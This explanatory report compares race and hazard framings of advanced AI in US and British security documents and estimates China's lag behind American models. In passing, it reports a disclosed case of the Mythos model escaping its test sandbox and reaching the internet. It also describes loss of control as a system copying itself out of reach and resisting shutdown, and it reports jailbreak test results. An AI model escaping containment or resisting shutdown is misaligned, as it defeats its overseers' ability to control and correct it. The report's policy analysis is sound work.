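# Why national security documents treat advanced AI as a race more than as a hazard

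## What are the race framing and the hazard framing?

In national strategies, intelligence assessments, defence directives and action plans, governments frame advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems now in use and their expected successors) in two ways. The race framing treats AI mainly as a contest between states, in which the biggest danger is that a rival gets ahead. The hazard framing treats AI mainly as a source of harm that governments should prevent or contain, whoever builds it. Many observers think security documents, especially American ones, lean towards the race framing, but they disagree about why and about whether this is itself dangerous.

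### One model, described twice

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times and had missed the flaw each time. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company's previous model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic gave the new model to eleven partner organisations and some forty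 others so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

The race framing is about who will have such a model next. In August the Chinese company Zhipu claimed that its model GLM-5.3 matched the leading American ones at finding bugs, and reported 2,436 flaws across 269 software projects. These are Zhipu's own figures, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also reports that the model did worse than Western ones on other security and coding tests. If the claim holds even roughly, the American lead in this skill lasted about four months. President Donald Trump had already used the race framing in May, when he called off the signing of an order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according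 to Binkley's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) for the Associated Press.

In the hazard framing, the same story is about whether anyone can contain the technology. When Anthropic published its technical account, more than 99% of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, stresses the company's disclosure that the model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it during tests, and connected to the internet. He expects attempts to stop the spread of such abilities to fail, because AI companies usually reproduce one another's advances within months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell took the hazard seriously enough to call Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting in April, according to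 Fortune (2026). Zhipu's announcement is bad news in this framing too, but because one more developer now has a tool that works against software that everyone, including Chinese banks and hospitals, depends on.

### Four features

The two framings differ on what the danger is, who is responsible for it, what would count as success, and which measures are preferable.

| | Race framing | Hazard framing |
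|---|---|---|
| The danger | A rival gets ahead and turns its lead into military or economic power | AI does serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control |
| Who causes it | A rival state, in American documents usually China | Anyone who builds or uses the technology, including companies at home, or the AI system itself |
| Success | Keeping or widening a lead | Avoiding the harm, whoever leads |
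| Typical measures | Faster adoption, light regulation, more computing power, export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad) | Testing before release, limits on dangerous models, reporting of incidents, agreements that include rivals |

The last row is the least reliable guide to which framing officials are using, because some measures serve both. The reason officials give for a measure is better evidence than the measure itself. For example, guarding a model against theft keeps it from both Beijing and criminals. A government may want to see a model before its release to judge whether it is safe, or to give its own agencies a head start.

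The same person or document can use both framings. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread beyond people who would use them carefully, and a few paragraphs later gave their emergence as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The full title of President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security mentions both advancing American leadership and fostering safety, as shown in *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. At a summit of Pacific economies in November 2026, Trump called his country the world leader, added that "we have to be careful", and then rejected any global regulation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

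Commentators also mix the two framings. In October 2026, several European governments took websites offline because researchers had found flaws, with the help of AI, in PHP, the programming language behind most of the web. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* presents the episode as a warning to everyone who runs software, then concludes that what matters is "who gets there first". Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* reports that a week after the disclosure, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China had patched 4%. These figures measure how well each country handles a hazard, but Che uses them to ask which country will come out ahead.

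It takes some judgement to tell which framing a document emphasizes. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. He also requires that any AI security agencies adopt be reliable and controllable, and he sets deadlines for safeguards as well as for faster purchasing. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Vinh Nguyen, a former official of the National Security Agency (NSA), disagrees in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. The text supports both readings, but the safeguards mostly concern whether a tool will work, stay secure and remain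 under the chain of command's control when an American agency uses it. The memorandum gives little attention to the harm a model might do to the world at large, which is the core of the hazard framing.

### The ideas behind the two framings

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A model that finds software flaws better than nearly any human might qualify if it could also do the work of an accountant, a lawyer and a biologist, but that one skill would not be enough.

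Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, such as a system that designs weapons, chips and its own successors better than any human laboratory could. But when an American official uses the word after 29 September 2026, it may mean an ordinary chatbot. On that date Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence and other non-statutory documents. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition.

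A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers expect it to come about. They expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research, so that progress no longer waits for human researchers and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then turns its better AI into weapons, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's means of nuclear retaliation, and can force every other AI programme to stop. If all of these steps hold, a lead of a few months could permanently decide who dominates.

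The writer Dan Wang doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on advanced AI, any more than it could on the atomic bomb, unless its advantage were decisive at once. He argues that Chinese laboratories are behind the American ones, but not by years, so they would probably follow soon after. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, worries about the metaphor because a race implies a finish line and a winner. He grants that it mattered a great deal who had the bomb first in the Second World War, but he is less sure that it made much difference to come second or third during the Cold War. Scholars have a related reservation about the phrase "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers tend to avoid the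 phrase for AI as a whole, because AI has uses across the entire economy and is not a particular weapon.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. A full case would be a system that copies itself to computers its makers cannot reach and resists every attempt to shut it down. Mythos's escape from its sandbox was a small containment failure that fell far short of this, because Anthropic still had the model and went on to supply it to partners.

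Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect superintelligence to destroy or permanently disempower humanity largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They differ on whether its operators will be able to control it, and this is the sharpest difference between the two framings. Coming first is worth almost any sacrifice if the operators can control it, but the winner gains nothing if they can't. A third camp expects AI to take over a great deal of human work without giving anyone dominion or ending civilisation. The race framing can rest on that view too, because a government may want to lead in AI for growth and exports, as it might in cars or aircraft, without thinking about superintelligence at all.

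In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Mythos is an example, because a model that finds holes in American networks so that engineers can close them would find holes in Chinese networks just as well. Officials in Beijing cannot tell which use Washington intends, so it is prudent for them to assume the worse one and build their own model. Even an offer of restraint can seem threatening. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. According to one study that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Formal models of racing build on the same dilemma.

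### Who writes the documents

National strategies come from a country's leaders. In the United States the president issues the National Security Strategy, which White House staff draft with the departments, and the Pentagon writes a matching defence strategy. Presidents use memoranda and executive orders to turn such priorities into instructions with deadlines. Intelligence agencies write threat assessments, the best known of which is the Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence community's yearly public report. Defence directives are rules the Pentagon sets for its own forces. The main one here, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomy in weapons, and NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it. AI action plans usually come from officials responsible for science, technology or industry, so they cover research funding and data centres as much as security.

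Authorship matters because each of these offices has its own job, and readers can learn as much from a document's list of recipients as from its wording. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI. He did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body that tests AI models for the government.

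### Telling the explanations apart

There are six main explanations for the race framing. The simplest is that it describes China accurately. The others are the missions of security agencies, habits of threat perception (including securitisation, in which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures), the influence of the AI industry, hawkishness towards China, and the difficulty of weighing uncertain catastrophes. Several of these would lead to the same sentence in a strategy document, so wording alone is not enough to distinguish them.

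The timing of race language can help show what causes it. If officials are describing China correctly, the language should grow as Chinese models improve. If hawkishness drives it, it should follow the politics of the China debate, whatever the models can do. If it comes from agency missions, it should have been there from the start and changed little. The title of Biden's October 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), doesn't mention a rival. The 2024 memorandum put leadership first and safety last, and Trump rescinded and replaced it with NSPM-11. The changes so far count against any explanation that treats the framing as constant. But Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington, so a shift that month fits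 a change of president and a change in what Chinese models could do equally well.

Comparing agencies and countries gets around part of this difficulty. If an agency's mission affects how it describes AI, offices within one government should describe the same model differently. In April 2026, the officials who raised the alarm about Mythos with the banks were those responsible for the financial system, which is the right kind of evidence, though only a single case. Comparing countries tests whether the facts about China determine the language. If they do, allies that face the same China and read much the same intelligence should use similar language. Where they don't, American politics or institutions must explain part of the difference.

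Mythos was strong new evidence of a hazard, and US policy changed afterwards, though its stated aim changed much less. On 2 June, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Cameron (2026) called this a sharp change of course in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. But the order still refers to "our global AI dominance", and it rules out using the scheme to create any compulsory licence. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September, Trump refused, citing the contest against China, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In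 October he put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose task, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps leading the world.

The framing should have shifted further than this after April if it simply reflected the facts, but the June order should not have appeared at all if the framing rested on habit alone. American documents would be just as informative in the opposite case, where Chinese laboratories fell several years behind, but that has not happened yet.

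## Do security documents really treat AI mainly as a race?

Security documents treat AI mainly as a race in their aims, but much less in their contents. The usual evidence is four American texts: President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security of October 2024, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the National Security Strategy of late 2025 and the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026. The first three make American leadership in AI their only goal or the first of several. All except the National Security Strategy also discuss hazards. They often discuss criminals or hostile states misusing AI, less often discuss accidents with military systems, and contain very little about loss of control.

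### The stated aims

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and to help build international rules for it. He also warned that the country could lose ground to strategic competitors if it moved too slowly, which framed AI as a race. But he made safety part of what the country had to lead in, so it could have had the best models in the world and still failed at the first objective.

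The Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and his national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it. Its two-page introduction calls AI a race five times. It begins by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The introduction covers hazards in one paragraph of two sentences, which commits to preventing the misuse and theft of American technology and watching for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

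AI is a minor subject in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), whose 29-page body uses the term five times. The most prominent mention is in a list of core national interests, which says that American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing should "drive the world forward". Elsewhere the strategy says that cheap energy will help the country keep its advantage in AI, that research should preserve its military edge, that the Gulf states have come to support American AI, and that the Middle East is a promising place for AI investment. None of the five mentions concerns harm that AI might do.

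The omission of AI hazards is weaker evidence than it looks. The strategists set out to write a short document, and they complain that earlier strategies were "laundry lists". They don't mention pandemics either. They focus mostly on dangers from governments, cartels and migration, so they may have left out AI hazards because of how they define national security, not because of any view about AI.

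The Annual Threat Assessment is a fairer test because its purpose is to list dangers. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, divides it into threats to the homeland, technological challenges (AI and quantum computing) and a mixed group of other threats. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), AI is far more prominent than in the previous two editions. But much of what the intelligence agencies count as a threat is a rival's success. They describe China as the most capable competitor and warn that other powers' progress in AI is challenging American economic and security advantages.

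Race language is also an imperfect guide to policy. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the Action Plan's rhetoric with the administration's decision to let the chip designer Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. A government concerned only with staying ahead would probably not have allowed those sales. The documents are evidence of how officials justify their decisions, which sometimes have other causes.

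### How much room hazards get

The four texts differ too much to compare by word count, so it is better to count the units that make up each one. The Action Plan has 30 policy headings. Eight are mainly about harm or failure: research on interpreting and controlling AI, evaluations, deepfakes in court, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, secure design, incident response, national security risks in the most advanced models, and biosecurity. A stricter count would be five, leaving out the research, evaluations and secure design, which mostly concern whether a tool works for its user.

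Most of the plan's other headings concern permits, the electricity grid, training, scientific data and the use of AI in government, and few are about China. The signatories justify this programme by the race, but much of it would suit a government that cared only about economic growth. The plan also gives noticeable space to hazards. An outside summary, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities, though the summary still awaits a second editor's check.

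Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. Her statement, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), is the best short text for a sentence count of the assessment. Eight sentences deal with AI. One ranks China as the leading competitor, one describes the technology, and six concern dangers such as cyberattacks and AI-designed weapons.

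| | Share given to hazards | Misuse | Accidents in military use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | A safety condition in 3 of 3 objectives | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Rules for agencies' own systems | Tests for malicious behaviour by models acting alone |
| White House Action Plan, July 2025 | 8 of 30 headings | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, deepfakes | Reliability of military AI | Research on control, without naming the danger |
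| White House National Security Strategy, late 2025 | 0 of 5 mentions | None | None | None |
| Gabbard on the threat assessment, March 2026 | 6 of 8 sentences | Cyberattacks, weapons design | Targeting and battlefield decisions | A call for humans to stay in control |

These shares describe each text separately and should not be added together. Another reader might classify a heading or a sentence differently, but no plausible recount would make the National Security Strategy a document about AI hazards, or Gabbard's statement one mainly about a race.

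### Misuse

The Action Plan's strongest hazard provision is about biology, and it is surprisingly strict for a plan whose first policy heading is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The plan calls for every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. It also calls for the government to enforce this rule instead of relying on voluntary promises. The danger is that a malicious customer from any country could use AI to help make a pathogen.

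The provisions on testing treat AI as both a hazard and a race. The White House acknowledges that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it asks CAISI to work with developers to evaluate these models. Part of its reason is that American models are ahead, so their dangers are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". It also asks CAISI to assess Chinese and other rival models and report on the state of the international competition.

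Hazards tend to go unmentioned when they conflict with the aim of leading. The signatories encourage companies to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They argue that such models help startups and researchers and have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards. They don't discuss what happens if an open-weight model turns out to be good at attacking hospitals, although its developer could not take back the copies.

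Domestic politics also affects which hazards the documents include. In the Action Plan, the White House tells federal standards officials to delete misinformation from their framework for managing AI risks. Defense One notes that the 2026 threat assessment has no meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation or election interference, though senior officials raised it repeatedly at the 2024 hearing. AI-made fakes had spread in the meantime, but the Republican Party had by then spent two years dismantling government efforts against misinformation, which explains the omission better than any change in the threat.

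### Accidents in military use

American officials do write about military AI going wrong, but mostly as a question of whether commanders can rely on it. The Action Plan says the armed forces should adopt AI "aggressively" while keeping it secure and reliable. It proposes a proving ground for autonomous systems, and says that once AI has successfully taken over a task, the Pentagon should make the change permanent as quickly as practicable. According to Defense One, the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment warns of dangers in AI autonomy that people need to engineer out before they deploy it widely.

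The framework issued with Biden's memorandum forbade agencies to take humans out of decisions on using nuclear weapons. It lapsed when NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum, and the White House gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. NSPM-11 defines the response to an AI incident as dealing with a system that performs worse than it should, or that loses or leaks data. Under this definition, a model that worked perfectly and helped a stranger make a pathogen would not count as an incident.

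### Loss of control

The 2024 memorandum gave the clearest American instruction on this hazard. In it, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to seek voluntary tests of at least two of the most advanced models within 180 days. The institute was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It was also to check whether they could carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the building of other models that could. These abilities fall short of loss of control, but they are among the first warning signs to look for.

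The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It argues that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so the country will get more out of AI once researchers have solved the problem. The plan does not express concern about loss of control or use the phrase, but someone with that concern would start from the same premise and ask whether companies should build much more powerful systems before the problem is solved.

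Gabbard went further in March 2026, telling senators that it was critical for humans to remain in control of how people use AI, and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She did not say whether she meant systems that escape their makers or something like enemy drones that choose their own targets, and the phrase could mean either. In both cases, her concern was control of AI rather than who is ahead. She had said at the start that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessment and not her personal views.

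The inclusion of AI's dangers is all the more notable because Gabbard said the assessment followed the priorities of the National Security Strategy, which does not mention AI hazards. The foreword from her office, ODNI (2026), also cautioned against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". The agencies said little, though, about how large AI's dangers were. Gabbard projected that the number of missiles that could reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035, but gave no comparable estimate for AI.

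Some of the race framing comes from readers. Gabbard cited an August 2025 extortion campaign against governments, health services and religious institutions as an example of AI in cybercrime. Her delivered text attributes the campaign only to "cyber actors", but Defense One's report of the hearing calls it "China-run", which shifts the focus from the misuse of AI to rivalry with China.

### The British contrast

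Britain shares intelligence with the United States and has the same rival in China, yet in 2023 its government presented advanced AI to the world mainly as a hazard. That November it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed there that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. Their declaration covers misuse, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and failures to keep AI in line with human intentions. A discussion paper that the British technology department published shortly before the summit treats loss of control as a separate subject and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is.

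Even in Britain, the strongest hazard framing came from the people who organised the summit, and it had not reached the government's ordinary emergency planning. The National Risk Register of August 2023, the government's public guide to emergencies the country might face, classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that wears a country down. It scored the likelihood and impact of a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, but not of AI. Its examples of what might go wrong were more disinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a loss of economic competitiveness.

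In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. The timing suggests American influence, because Vice President JD Vance had attacked heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris three days earlier. But the change did not commit Britain to a race. Kyle narrowed the list of harms without making a rival's progress the main concern, and the institute went on studying loss of control. That June the American AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

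Britain is an imperfect comparison. It has no company of its own competing for first place in AI, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American group, so its government gives up less by talking about hazards and gains a diplomatic role. The comparison is also complicated because the United States used hazard framing when it signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit, then race framing in its security papers a year later. Still, the British documents show that a government can examine China closely without describing AI as a race.

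American officials know about the hazards, but since 2025 they have made leadership in AI the aim of their strategies and have tended to treat hazards as obstacles to using AI or as things an adversary might do with it. They discuss misuse much more readily than loss of control, although they admit nobody can reliably predict how the models will behave. The wording also differed between a strategy and an intelligence briefing produced a few months apart under the same president, so a change of administration cannot explain all of the variation.

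## How close is China, and what did the DeepSeek shock change?

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones, so officials have good reason to call China a serious rival. That rivalry partly explains why they treat AI as a race. But American leaders had already made leadership in AI their top priority before DeepSeek startled them in January 2025, and they have kept it there whether the latest tests showed China catching up or falling further behind.

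### How evaluators measure the gap

The most common way to measure the gap uses benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks given to many models. Evaluators find the American model that scored about as well as a new Chinese one and count how many months earlier it came out. CAISI (2026) did this in April 2026 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, using nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old.

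To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and sets the probability of success at 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). The evaluators then fit the abilities and difficulties to all the results. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time.

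The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The results DeepSeek chose to publish would put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure of eight months is more credible because it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. Developers can also tune a model to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two, though running those models through outside hosting services may lower their scores on private tests.

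Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at four months in May 2026, partly because it measures the lag differently. It compared the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, with the best closed ones on an index of many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. They treated the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

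The estimated gap also depends on which American model it is measured from. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's index and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It came out more than eight months after GPT-5 but only five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of model can change the estimate by about three months. Epoch also warns that leading American companies don't always release their best models. The gap between the two countries' best models may therefore be larger than the gap between their released models.

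Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

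Estimates for its successor, GLM-5.3, also differ. US government testers put it about four months behind in cyber skills, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months. The Chinese models seem closer to American ones on single steps than on long operations. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that it could complete only three of 13 long attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

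| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap between American and Chinese models was growing or shrinking by the end of 2026. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' article on the findings, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), adds that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that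 the gap could grow to nine months. It cited a different index, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, but that index had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, is eleven times as high. A 2025 survey of 500 AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that about three quarters of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, although it covered only a small part of the world's total. Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. It therefore matters more to a government that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces than to one worried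 about a single dangerous tool, which will care more about the lag in months.

China does best on adoption, largely because its models are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run of its network attack cost about $85 with the American models it used for comparison and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. In November, the Israeli company A Security tested how well models could find flaws it had planted in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and cost less than a tenth as much per flaw as the cheapest of the five. A Security did not test Anthropic's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, although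 much of that use is hard to track.

### What American agencies have concluded

The intelligence agencies' public judgements fit these measurements but are much vaguer. In the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, they said China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also described a boom in Chinese generative AI and called Chinese firms world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. In 2026 they called China the most capable competitor, which would be true whether China were one month or five years behind, as long as no other country was closer.

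In its December 2025 annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon judged that China's progress on language and reasoning models during 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models. It also described military uses of AI, such as unmanned systems, intelligence analysis and help with command decisions. A good chatbot is only indirect evidence of military capability, because armed forces also need suitable data, secure networks and officers who trust the system.

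CAISI has published the most precise American judgements, and its early results were reassuring for Washington. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, an evaluation called for in the Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model did comparable work for 35% less money. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

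Later evaluations were less reassuring for the United States. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking still lagged the leading American models, but saw it as a sign that more Chinese companies were becoming competitive. By May 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and put its general ability level with that of an American model from December 2025. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 80% for Mythos.

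The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together later that month. One test measured how far models could get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best models achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice on the target, on about 20 of 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 is still dangerous despite this gap. In one of ten attempts, it completed an entire network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

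CAISI's published record may be incomplete. In August 2026, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about press reports that the White House had ousted two CAISI leaders and that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments. Khanna (2026) also objected to CAISI's refusal to release findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. What CAISI did publish has some independent support, because it and UK AISI separately found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of the same American model.

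### How the DeepSeek shock happened

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and was little known outside the field when it released V3, an open-weight model, on 26 December 2024. Its researchers reported that the final training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. They said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

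On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of its V3 model trained further to reason step by step before answering. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that it rivalled o1 at one thirtieth of the cost. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

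On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Investors feared that if a good model cost under $6 million, technology companies would not need the billions of dollars of chips they had planned to buy. But they were comparing the cost of renting chips for one training run with budgets that included buildings, research and years of service to customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that week that his company had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training a comparable model. He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but his figure was a fairer comparison. Less than six months later, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

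Even so, DeepSeek's efficiency was real. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took about a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, and V3 scored higher. The practical effect was smaller at first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding that American companies sell.

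The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison was misleading because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, while DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI had first shown the public four months earlier. Trump treated the release as a commercial surprise, calling it a "wake-up call" for American industry but welcoming the prospect of cheaper AI. Three months later, in April, the House Select Committee on China treated DeepSeek as a security threat. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, probably copying American models and using tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips.

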